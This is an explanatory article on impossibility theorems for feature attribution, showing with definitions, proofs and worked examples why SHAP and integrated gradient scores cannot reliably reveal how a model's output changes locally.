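# Impossibility theorems for feature attribution: what SHAP, integrated gradients and similar scores cannot reveal about a model

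## What does a feature attribution say, and what do people read into it?

Feature attribution methods are used to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They give each feature of the input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. The features might be income and debt in a bank's credit model, or single pixels in an image classifier. Researchers have applied the two best-known methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, to clinical trials, intensive-care alarms, cancer diagnosis and the chemistry of binding.

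Most people who look at feature attribution scores want to know how the model's output would change if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a wide range of models, neither SHAP nor integrated gradients can guarantee a better answer to that question than random guessing. The theorem depends on a difference between what the scores measure and what users think they measure, which is already visible in the scores' definitions.

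### From slopes to baselines

A model here is a function $f$ that takes a list of $p$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$, and returns a number $f(x)$. In the bank's case, $x_1$ might be an applicant's income, $x_2$ her debt, and $f(x)$ the model's estimate of how likely the bank is to approve her. An attribution for that prediction is a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$, one per feature, each of which can be positive, negative or zero.

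The plainest candidate for the scores is the gradient, the list of the function's slopes at $x$:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ moves by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Its well-known weakness is that outputs often level off, which is called saturation. Above some income, for example, a further rise makes no difference to the model's output. The slope there is zero, even if the applicant's high income is the whole reason for her good rating. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives saturation as the reason a feature can matter a good deal to a prediction and still get a gradient near zero.

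The remedy was to compare the input being explained with a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of reference inputs. For an image, the baseline might be an all-black picture. For tabular data, it is often the training set, so the method compares the input with a typical case.

### SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for splitting a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Let $S$ be a set of features that are "present", meaning that they keep their values from $x$, while the absent ones take values from the baseline distribution $\mu$. The model's average output in that situation is

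$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(x_S, X_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The SHAP score of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\Big( v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \Big).$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves out feature $j$. The bracket is the change in output when $j$ joins $S$, and the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$ in a random ordering of the features. If we start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, the formula gives the change in output when we switch $j$, averaged over all possible orders.

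Lundberg and Lee originally defined $v(S)$ with a conditional average, in which the absent features take values that typically accompany those of the present features. To make it easier to compute, they approximated it with the simpler average above, which ignores the correlation between present and absent features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with both versions. The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, because that feature correlates with one the model does use. The simpler version evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur in reality. Common software computes the simpler version, which is also the one Bilodeau and colleagues analysed.

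Integrated gradients (IG) keeps the slopes but collects them along a route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the slope for feature $j$ along the way, and multiplies the result by the distance that the feature travelled:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

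If the model's output rises and then levels off between the baseline and the input, integrated gradients (IG) still counts the rise. When the baseline is a distribution instead of a single input, IG averages the attributions over that distribution.

### One small model, three attributions

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

SHAP averages a feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can change. If $x_1$ changes first, it moves from 0 to 2 while $x_2$ is still 0, and the output stays at 0. If it changes second, $x_2$ is already 3 and the output rises from 0 to 6. The average is 3, so $x_1$ gets a score of 3, and so does $x_2$ by the same reasoning.

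For IG, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which is $3\alpha$ and averages $3/2$ over the route. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives 3. For $x_2$ the slope is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and the distance is 3, so the score is again 3. (The agreement with SHAP is a feature of this example. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with the same baseline, SHAP gives $1/2$ and $1/2$ where IG gives $2/3$ and $1/3$.)

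The gradient at $(2,3)$ is 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, and the sum, 5, has no particular meaning. A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 6 for each feature and a total of 12, twice the output. The SHAP and IG scores add up to 6, the difference between the output and the baseline output.

### Completeness and linearity

That last fact holds generally, and its name is completeness. A method is complete if, for every model, baseline and input,

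$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

In words, the scores add up to the model's output at this input minus its average output on the baseline.

Linearity, in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues use, concerns models without interactions between features. Suppose that $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, a sum of functions of one feature each. A linear method then gives feature $j$ the score that it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model:

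$$\phi_j(f, \mu, x) = \phi_j(f_j, \mu_j, x_j),$$

with $\mu_j$ standing for the baseline values of feature $j$ alone. Other authors use the word for a broader condition, that the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their attributions. Add the rule that a feature the model ignores scores zero, and the narrower condition follows.

For models of this kind, linearity reduces the problem to a single feature, and completeness then fixes that feature's score at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j)$, the value of its own function at this input minus that function's average over the baseline. Any two methods with both properties must therefore give the same scores on every such model, however differently they compute them.

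SHAP is complete and linear. So is IG if the model meets a technical condition, which is needed because the original claim of completeness was too broad. It is enough for $f$ to be continuously differentiable, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a weaker condition. The gradient is linear but not complete, as the sum of 5 showed. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is not complete either. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs of $f$ at points around $x$ and uses its coefficients as scores. With its usual settings, LIME is not guaranteed to be either complete or linear.

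Completeness inspired confidence because it gives the scores a unit. Complete scores are amounts of output that add up to the whole difference from the baseline, whereas gradients of 3 and 2 support little more than a ranking. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Completeness also handles the simplest case of saturation, because if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, that feature must receive the entire difference in output. The argument for linearity is more practical. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble of models that vote with fixed weights, where one would like the ensemble's attribution to be the same weighted mixture of the members' attributions.

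Lundberg and Lee then proved a uniqueness theorem for attributions that approximate the model by adding up one score per present feature. They required completeness (which they call local accuracy), a zero score for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing. For a given way of handling absent features, only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. A practitioner could reasonably conclude that SHAP was the correct method and that its rivals were approximations or mistakes.

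Kumar and colleagues objected that attractive mathematical properties need not match what people expect of an explanation. The objection still applies if one accepts every condition in the theorem, because the conditions all concern what a feature contributes when it goes from absent to present, not the effect of a small change in the value of a feature that is already present.

### The question that users bring

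A bank customer with an income of 40,000 might ask whether the model would rate her more highly if she earned 43,000 and nothing else about her changed. This is a local counterfactual question, which is about how the output would change if one feature $j$ moved from its current value $x_j$ to another value between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$ while the others stayed fixed. If $\delta$ is 5,000, for example, the answer depends only on how the model treats her at incomes between 35,000 and 45,000, and not on its behaviour at 15,000 or for the average customer.

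Bilodeau and colleagues identify two inferences people draw from feature attributions. The first is that a positive score means raising the feature would raise the model's output. The second is that a zero score means the output does not depend on the feature. Researchers have drawn this second inference in published work on who should be eligible for clinical trials.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, observed people making the first inference. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each saw SHAP scores for a fictional applicant, Alex, whom a neural network had given 31 points towards a higher credit limit. The interviewees generally had no difficulty identifying which features had the largest scores, or whether a feature had pushed Alex's result up or down. They also had to say whether the result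 would go up or down if one of Alex's features increased "while the other factors stayed the same", which is almost exactly the local counterfactual question. SHAP scores alone cannot answer it, but four of the nine answered from the sign and size of the score. One of them said of three features with negative scores, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Nine interviews are too few to show how common the habit is. It does seem hard to change, because seeing the SHAP scores beside two other explanations, including a chart of how the output responds to each feature, did not reliably lead people to revise their earlier readings.

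Suppose the bank's model gives customers a 50% chance of approval on average and this customer 70%, and SHAP assigns +15 points to income, +10 to credit history and −5 to debt. Completeness only requires these scores to add up to the 20-point difference between her and the average. The +15 is income's share of that difference, so it depends on the incomes of the customers in the baseline, many of whom may earn far more or far less than she does. The score can be correct even if earning an extra 3,000 would leave her chance of approval unchanged or lower it.

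Let $f(x) = x(4 - x)$ be a model with one feature, with the input at 3 and the baseline at 0. The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method must give the feature a score of +3. If the feature rises from 3 to 3.5, the output drops to 1.75. The positive score correctly reflects the increase in output from the baseline to the input, but it is misleading about the effect of raising the feature further.

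The product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2,3)$ is a counterexample to the zero reading if we move the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$. Because $x_1$ then has the same value in the input as in the baseline, SHAP and IG both give it 0 and give $x_2$ the full 6. Yet raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 lifts the output from 6 to 9. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar product and conclude that each attribution is valid relative to its baseline.

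These two examples depend on particular details: where the first model has a hump, and a second baseline that happens to equal the input in one feature. With a real model and a sensible baseline, the two readings may be right nearly always. Showing that practitioners can't rely on this takes a general result, which Bilodeau and colleagues provide for rich classes of models.

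## What does the main impossibility theorem prove?

Bilodeau and colleagues turn the customer's question into a choice in which a user looks at the scores for one prediction and has to say which of two ways the model behaves around that input. The theorem proves that no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, which some rule should do if the scores carry information about the behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues posted the result in December 2022, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2024. The proof is short, and models with a single feature are enough to show how it works.

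### Two hypotheses about one model

Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a distance $\delta$. Call the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$ the neighbourhood, and let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two functions on it.

 Each function is a candidate for how the output moves when feature $j$ moves within that interval and the other features stay where they are. For the bank customer who earns 40,000, with $\delta$ at 5,000, $g_1$ might climb steadily between 35,000 and 45,000 while $g_0$ falls. The null hypothesis is that the model follows $g_0$:

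$$f(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\,t,\,x_{j+1},\dots,x_p) = g_0(t) \quad \text{for all } t \in [x_j-\delta,\ x_j+\delta].$$

The alternative hypothesis is the same statement with $g_1$. The model class $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. The set $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models in $\mathcal{F}$ that satisfy the null hypothesis, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains those that satisfy the alternative. Any two models in $\mathcal{F}_0$ give the same output for this customer at every income between 35,000 and 45,000, but their outputs can be completely different for someone who earns 90,000.

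The choice of $g_0$ and $g_1$ depends on what the user wants to know. Recourse means telling a person which change to their input would improve the model's decision, so the user must distinguish a rising function from a falling one. A user who suspects that the model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, needs to distinguish a flat function from one that varies.

A hypothesis test is a rule $h$ that maps the list of scores to the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis and decides for $g_1$. For example, the rule "say that the output rises if income has a positive score" always returns 0 or 1. If a test returns 0.7, the user rejects at random with probability 0.7. The user may design the test with full knowledge of $x$, the baseline, $\delta$, $g_0$ and $g_1$, but the test's only information about the model is its scores.

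Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It commits a type I error if it rejects the null hypothesis when the null is true, and a type II error if it accepts the null when the alternative is true. Specificity is one minus the type I error rate, and sensitivity is one minus the type II error rate, each taken at the least favourable model:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big(1 - h(\phi(f))\big), \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

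Here $\phi(f)$ is the list of scores for model $f$ at $x$, and "inf" means the smallest value over the set, or the value that the set approaches. (The full paper swaps the two error types at the point where it defines these terms. A short summary by Bilodeau and colleagues has them in the usual order, and the theorem comes out the same either way because it treats the two symmetrically.)

In medicine, sensitivity and specificity are frequencies. A specificity of 95% means that 95 of every 100 healthy patients test negative, so a few wrong results lower it only slightly. Under the definition above, a single model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ that the test always gets wrong reduces the specificity to zero. This definition suits a user who wants a guarantee about her own model, because she can't know whether it is one the test gets wrong.

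A test that guesses at random rejects the null hypothesis with a fixed probability $q$, whatever the model or its scores. Its sensitivity is therefore $q$ and its specificity is $1 - q$, which always add up to one. For example, flipping a fair coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

### The statement

The main theorem, Theorem 3.3 in the paper, says that every test based on the scores of a complete and linear method satisfies

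$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h).$$

The result holds for any two piecewise linear behaviours $g_0$ and $g_1$, provided that the model class can represent piecewise linear functions (continuous functions made of straight pieces) and the baseline does not lie entirely inside the neighbourhood. Random guessing already achieves equality, so no way of interpreting the scores has a better guarantee than tossing a suitably biased coin.

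The theorem assumes an easier task than users face in practice. The user has the exact scores, although software usually estimates SHAP from a sample. She also only has to choose between two particular functions, whereas a real customer wants to know whether the output rises at all, and a function can rise in many ways. Adding functions to $\mathcal{F}_0$ or $\mathcal{F}_1$ adds cases where the test could fail, so specificity and sensitivity cannot increase and the inequality still holds.

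### The score in a model without interactions

The proof uses only additive models, the sums of one-feature functions $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$ for which completeness and linearity together leave just one possible score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j).$$

An additive model can be split into its parts in more than one way. For example, one could subtract 5 from $f_1$ and add it to $f_2$. The formula gives the same result either way, because the constant appears in both terms and cancels.

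One can check the formula directly for SHAP. When the features in $S$ are present and the others come from the baseline, the average output of an additive model is

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} \mathbb{E}\, f_i(X_i).$$

Adding feature $j$ to $S$ replaces $\mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j)$ with $f_j(x_j)$ and changes nothing else. The change is therefore the same for every subset $S$, so its average over subsets is also $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j)$. For integrated gradients, the slope with respect to feature $j$ is the slope of $f_j$. Integrating it along the line from a baseline input $x'$ to $x$ gives $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$, and averaging over the baseline gives the same formula. A kink in $f_j$ doesn't affect the integral, since the line crosses it at a single point.

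SHAP works best on additive models. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the common version of SHAP recovers the one-feature functions of an additive model exactly, even if the features depend on each other. The proof of the impossibility theorem therefore doesn't rely on interactions between features, or on the correlations that Kumar and colleagues worried about. The scores in the proof are correct but still don't help answer the local question.

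This follows from the formula. The first term is the height of $f_j$ at the single point $x_j$, which does not depend on whether the function is rising or falling there. The second term is an average over the whole baseline, so the neighbourhood of $x_j$ counts only in proportion to the weight the baseline gives it. Bordt and von Luxburg go further, writing that Shapley values, "contrary to popular belief", do not depend on the local neighbourhood of the input. That is a slight overstatement if some of the baseline lies in the neighbourhood, but they are right that the scores have no direct connection with the gradient at $x$.

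Even a straight line illustrates this. If $f_j(t) = w t$, the formula gives $w$ times the difference between $x_j$ and its baseline average. A negative score can therefore come from a helpful feature with a below-average value or a harmful feature with an above-average value. The advice to the customer would be opposite in the two cases.

### Any behaviour with any score

A model's designer (or an unlucky training run) can change the second term without changing the model's behaviour near $x$. By Theorem 3.4, for every piecewise linear behaviour $g$ near $x$ and every number $s$, there is a model that behaves like $g$ near $x$ and gives feature $j$ the score $s$.

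To build one, let $f_j$ equal $g$ on the neighbourhood and extend it to the left in any continuous way. Let $u = x_j + \delta$ be the right-hand end of the neighbourhood. Beyond $u$, let the function continue as a straight line with slope $b$:

$$f_j(t) = g(u) + b\,(t - u) \quad \text{for } t > u.$$

Changing $b$ leaves $f_j(x_j)$ alone, because $x_j$ lies to the left of $u$. It does change the baseline average, in proportion to

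$$c = \mathbb{E}\, \max(0,\ X_j - u),$$

which is the average distance by which baseline values overshoot $u$, counting as zero those that do not reach it. If $A$ is the score when $b = 0$, the score for general $b$ is

$$\phi_j = A - b\,c.$$

If $c$ is positive, setting $b = (A - s)/c$ produces the score $s$. If the baseline has no values to the right of the neighbourhood, the same construction works on the left.

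In the bank's case, $b$ controls how the model treats people who earn more than 45,000. The bank could lower the income score of a customer earning 40,000 by making its model far more favourable to these high earners, while changing nothing for anyone earning between 35,000 and 45,000. A pay rise to 43,000 would still have exactly the same effect on the model's output for her.

The paper's appendix uses a slightly different construction, in which the function jumps to zero outside an interval. A ReLU network, a common kind of neural network built from units that compute $\max(0, z)$, is always continuous, so it cannot reproduce the jump exactly. Bending the line at $u$ instead avoids this problem, because a single ReLU unit adds this kind of bend to a function.

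### A rising model and a falling one

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one-feature models, the input $x = 0.1$, a baseline uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and $\delta = 0.2$. The neighbourhood runs from $-0.1$ to $0.3$ and contains a fifth of the baseline. The model can be changed over the other four fifths to adjust the score.

Let the first model rise near $x$, with $f(t) = t$ up to $0.3$ and slope $b$ after that. Its output at $x$ is $0.1$. The baseline has density $\tfrac12$, so the average output is

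$$\mathbb{E} f(X) = \frac12\int_{-1}^{0.3} t\,dt + \frac12 \int_{0.3}^{1} \big(0.3 + b(t-0.3)\big)\,dt = -0.2275 + 0.105 + 0.1225\,b.$$

Subtracting this from $0.1$ gives the score:

$$\phi = 0.2225 - 0.1225\,b.$$

When $b = 1$, the model is the line $f(t) = t$, whose average is zero, and the formula gives a score of $0.1$, as expected. The score is zero when $b = 1.816$.

The second model falls near $x$, with $f(t) = 0.2 - t$ up to $0.3$, and its output at $x$ is also $0.1$. If it continues with slope $-1.816$ beyond $0.3$, its output at every point is $0.2$ minus the first model's output. The first model's average output was $0.1$, so the second model's average is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, and its score is also zero.

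A user who receives this attribution sees a prediction of $0.1$ and a score of $0$ for both models. Raising the feature from $0.1$ to $0.2$ would move the first model's output up to $0.2$ and the second's down to $0$. The first model is $t + 0.816\,\max(0,\ t - 0.3)$ and the second is $0.2$ minus that expression, so a network with three ReLU units can represent either one. Because the first rises over the whole range and the second falls, even a user who knew in advance that the output moved in only one direction could not tell which.

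The zero is also misleading because people read it as "the model does not use this feature", but both models depend on the feature at every point. The score is zero because the output at $0.1$ happens to equal the average output.

The table gives the slope beyond $0.3$ that produces each score. It also includes a third model, which is flat at $0.1$ up to $0.3$.

| Score at $x = 0.1$ | Rising near $x$ | Falling near $x$ | Flat near $x$ |
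|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $1.816$ | $-1.816$ | $0$ |
| $1$ | $-6.35$ | $-9.98$ | $-8.16$ |
| $-1$ | $9.98$ | $6.35$ | $8.16$ |

All nine models output $0.1$ at $x$. The three in each row have the same score but behave differently near the input, while the three in each column behave identically near the input but have different scores. As Bilodeau and colleagues note, the user therefore cannot infer the local behaviour from the score, or the score from the local behaviour.

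All nine scores are correct. A score of $1$ means that the output of $0.1$ at $x$ is $1$ above the model's average of $-0.9$, which is true of all three models in the row. The lower rows need steep slopes because only the part of the baseline above $0.3$ is used to adjust the average. A user who could rule out such slopes would also rule out some of these models, but she would not rule out the pair in the first row so easily.

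### From a shared score to the bound

The impossibility theorem now follows. By Theorem 3.4, for any score $s$ there are models $f_0$ in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $f_1$ in $\mathcal{F}_1$ that both give feature $j$ the score $s$. The user also sees the scores of the other features, so these must match too. The simplest way to ensure this is to let both models ignore the other features, which then score zero. The models can also use the other features. Adding the same functions of those features to both models, chosen to be zero at $x$, keeps the scores equal.

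The test receives the same list of scores from $f_0$ and $f_1$, so it must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $q$ for both. It is right about $f_0$ with probability $1 - q$ and right about $f_1$ with probability $q$. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so they can be no higher than these:

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - q, \qquad \text{Sens}(h) \le q.$$

Adding the two gives $\text{Spec}(h) + \text{Sens}(h) \le 1$, which is the theorem.

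This last step is an extreme case of a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains that when a test must decide which of two distributions produced some random data, the smallest possible sum of its two error rates is one minus the total variation distance between the distributions. That distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In an ordinary study, a researcher can increase the distance by collecting more data. Here the data are the scores, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ produce exactly the same scores, so the distance is 0 and the error rates of any test sum to at least 1. Computing the scores more accurately would not change this.

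Theorem 3.4 in fact allows a stronger conclusion, because the two models need not share a score. Suppose that a test rejects with high probability at a score $s$ and with low probability at another score $s'$, the other features' scores being equal. Choose $f_0$ to have the score $s$ and $f_1$ to have the score $s'$. The test is then likely to be wrong about both, and

$$\text{Spec}(h) + \text{Sens}(h) \le 1 - \big(h(s) - h(s')\big).$$

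The more a test's result depends on the score of feature $j$, the worse its guarantee is. The usual rule, which reads the sign of the score, has the worst guarantee. It classifies a model as rising when the score is $1$ and falling when the score is $-1$, but the table contains a falling model with a score of $1$ and a rising model with a score of $-1$. Its specificity and sensitivity are therefore both zero, while a fair coin's are both one half.

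Although the sign rule has a worse guarantee than a coin flip, it could still be more accurate on most models. If the models people actually train rarely look like the ones in the lower rows of the table, reading the sign could be right nearly all the time. The proof doesn't include a probability distribution over models, so finding out how often the rule fails takes experiments.

### Is this only the loss of information in a summary?

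A sceptic might object that the result is obvious and needs no theorem. A model is a function with infinitely many values and an attribution is a list of $p$ numbers, so many different models must have the same attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that models with the same attribution score can differ in exactly the behaviour the user is testing, and that this holds for every pair of behaviours she might want to tell apart. This is a stronger result than showing that the scores lose information. Losing information is usually harmless, because a summary only has to keep what the question needs. A class's average mark discards almost everything about the individual pupils but still shows whether the class did better on average than last year. Similarly, a method that returned only "rising" or "falling" would discard far more about the model than SHAP does, but it would allow a perfect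 test of whether the output is rising or falling locally.

The gradient is a real method that also separates the two models. At $x = 0.1$ it is $1$ for the rising model and $-1$ for the falling one, even though, unlike SHAP, it ignores everything away from $x$. For the same reason, it would not separate two functions that agree near $x$ and differ further away. But it does show that the difficulty with complete and linear methods comes from what they measure, not from the limits of summarizing a model in $p$ numbers.

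One way to get the answer from SHAP scores is to use more than one attribution. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, discuss dependence plots, which show a feature's SHAP score against its value for many inputs. In an additive model, the points trace out the function $f_j$, shifted by a constant. In the example, a second score is enough to tell the two models apart, because both have a score of $0$ at $t = 0.1$, but at $t = 0.2$ the rising model has $0.1$ and the falling model has $-0.1$.

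This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the attribution for one input. It also gives little reason to use SHAP. The baseline average is the same in both scores and cancels, so their difference is $f(0.2) - f(0.1)$, which the user could have found by comparing the model's two outputs. The plot is reliable only when there are no interactions. Günther and colleagues show an example from a heart-disease model in which the SHAP scores for age rise with age among a patient and their 50 nearest neighbours in the data. When they varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The plot for age leaves out the scores of the other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and those scores can change with age too.

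### Several features at once

Users often care about several features at once. For example, a watermark covers many pixels, and a customer might plan to raise her income and pay off a debt in the same year. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, where $g_0$ and $g_1$ describe how the output responds when all the features in the group vary within their ranges.

A group of features is no harder to disguise than a single feature, even though the user sees several scores and completeness links them. Additive models show this. Each feature in the group has its own function with its own slope outside the neighbourhood, so the construction can set each score separately. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output at $x$ minus the baseline average, but changing the slopes also changes that average, so the condition still holds.

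Two copies of the earlier example show this. If $r$ is the rising model with score zero and $q$ is the falling one, then $r(x_1) + r(x_2)$ and $q(x_1) + q(x_2)$ both output $0.2$ at the input $(0.1, 0.1)$, and each feature scores zero in both models. Raising both features to $0.2$ doubles the first model's output to $0.4$ and reduces the second's to $0$. A third model, $r(x_1) + q(x_2)$, has the same output and scores at $(0.1, 0.1)$, but its output stays at $0.2$ after the same change.

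## What does the theorem assume, and which models and methods escape it?

The theorem may not apply to a particular use of SHAP or integrated gradients if one of its assumptions fails there. The assumptions concern the baseline, the models, the attribution method, what the user knows, and what kind of guarantee she wants. Several are weaker than they look, because the proof needs them only for very simple models.

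### Where the baseline lies

Bilodeau and colleagues require part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood. A training set used as the baseline almost always meets this condition. For the customer earning 40,000, one person in the bank's data who earns under 35,000 or over 45,000 is enough.

If the whole baseline lies inside the neighbourhood, changing the model elsewhere cannot shift the average. In an additive model the score is then $g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,g(X_j)$, where $g$ is the local behaviour, and a test can separate $g_0$ from $g_1$ whenever their scores differ. Choosing such a baseline is therefore one way to build a method for the local question.

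But a baseline inside the neighbourhood doesn't always help. If the baseline has the same value as $x$ in feature $j$, that feature scores zero, as $x_1$ did in the earlier product, and the user learns nothing about it. This often happens with images. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives the example of a model that recognises a blackbird. Against an all-black baseline, every black pixel of the bird scores zero, because IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

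### How flexible the model must be

The model class must contain functions that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks qualify, since *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that they compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. With $n$ inputs, they need at most $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil + 1$ layers, so a single input needs at most two, only one of them hidden. An additive model can place one such network per feature side by side, so one hidden layer is enough for every model in the proof, however many features there are.

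Many current networks are not piecewise linear. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests six image models, four of which use the smooth activations GELU or SiLU throughout, and describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. A network that uses smooth activations throughout can't reproduce a sharp bend exactly, so the theorem as stated does not quite cover it.

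The counterexample survives anyway. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so $\text{GELU}(z) - \text{GELU}(-z) = z$, and two units reproduce a straight line exactly. Take the earlier setting, with the input $0.1$, a uniform baseline from $-1$ to $1$ and the neighbourhood from $-0.1$ to $0.3$, and let

$$f(t) = t + b\,\frac{\text{GELU}\big(20(t - 0.3)\big)}{20}.$$

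With $b \approx 0.82$, the model's output at $0.1$ equals its average output, so the score is zero even though the function rises across the whole neighbourhood. Its mirror image, $2f(0.1) - f(t)$, has the same output at $0.1$ and the same score but falls across the neighbourhood. This construction works for any network whose last layer can flip the sign of its output and add a constant.

Linear models escape the theorem. If $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_p x_p + c$, feature $j$ scores its weight $w_j$ times the difference between $x_j$ and its baseline average, so the user can divide by that difference to recover $w_j$. Suppose the average income in the baseline is 55,000 and the customer's income of 40,000 scores −6 points. The weight is then 0.4 points per 1,000, and a rise of 3,000 would add 1.2 points. (If her income is exactly average, the score is zero whatever the weight, so the weight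 can't be recovered.) This works because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. A ReLU network is also linear in a small patch around almost every input, but its scores depend on all the other patches that the baseline reaches, so this local linearity doesn't help.

### Does a limit on steepness help?

Some of the models in the proof are very steep outside the neighbourhood, and they get steeper as the share of the baseline outside it shrinks. A user might therefore hope to rule them out with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

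Scaling the counterexample down brings it under any such limit. The rising and falling models from the worked example both score zero and are nowhere steeper than $1.816$. Multiplied by $0.1$, they still score zero and move in opposite directions, but their steepest slope is about $0.18$. Multiplying by $L/1.816$ brings them within a limit $L$.

The scaled models are also flatter near the input, which suggests that the limit might at least expose models with a steep local slope. It does not. The model

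$$f(t) = |t + 0.553| - 0.553$$

has a slope of $1$ everywhere to the right of $-0.553$ and $-1$ everywhere to the left. At $0.1$ it outputs $0.1$, which is also its average over the baseline, so it scores zero. So does its mirror image, $0.2 - f(t)$, which falls through the neighbourhood with slope $-1$. Neither model is steeper anywhere than it is at the input.

With a limit of $1$, the score carries a little information. No model that falls in a straight line through this neighbourhood can score above $0.325$, so a higher score would rule out such a fall. But a model that rises in a straight line there can't score above $0.345$, so its score can rule out a fall only in the narrow range between $0.325$ and $0.345$.

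A Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change when the input changes. If the constant is $1$, moving the feature from $0.1$ to $0.2$ changes the output by at most $0.1$. This bound requires no attribution, but exact Lipschitz constants of deep networks are intractable to compute, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

### Completeness, and when IG has it

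Sundararajan, Taly and Yan claimed that IG is complete for any model that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out two ways this fails. One is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point. IG adds up slopes, so it gives the feature a score of 0 where completeness requires 1.

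A more practical problem is that integrated gradients (IG) can give different scores for the same function, depending on how it is written. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives where $x_1 = x_2$. Those points form a single line, so the function is still differentiable almost everywhere, but the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on that line. Software still returns scores. The expressions $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ both equal $\max(x_1, x_2)$, but with the usual convention that the slope of $\max(0,z)$ at $z = 0$ is zero, IG gives $(1, 0)$ for the first and $(0, 1)$ for the second.

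Lerma and Lucas proved that IG is complete if the model has a finite Lipschitz constant and is differentiable at almost every point on the path. Ordinary networks have a finite constant on any bounded range of inputs, so in practice only the differentiability condition can fail.

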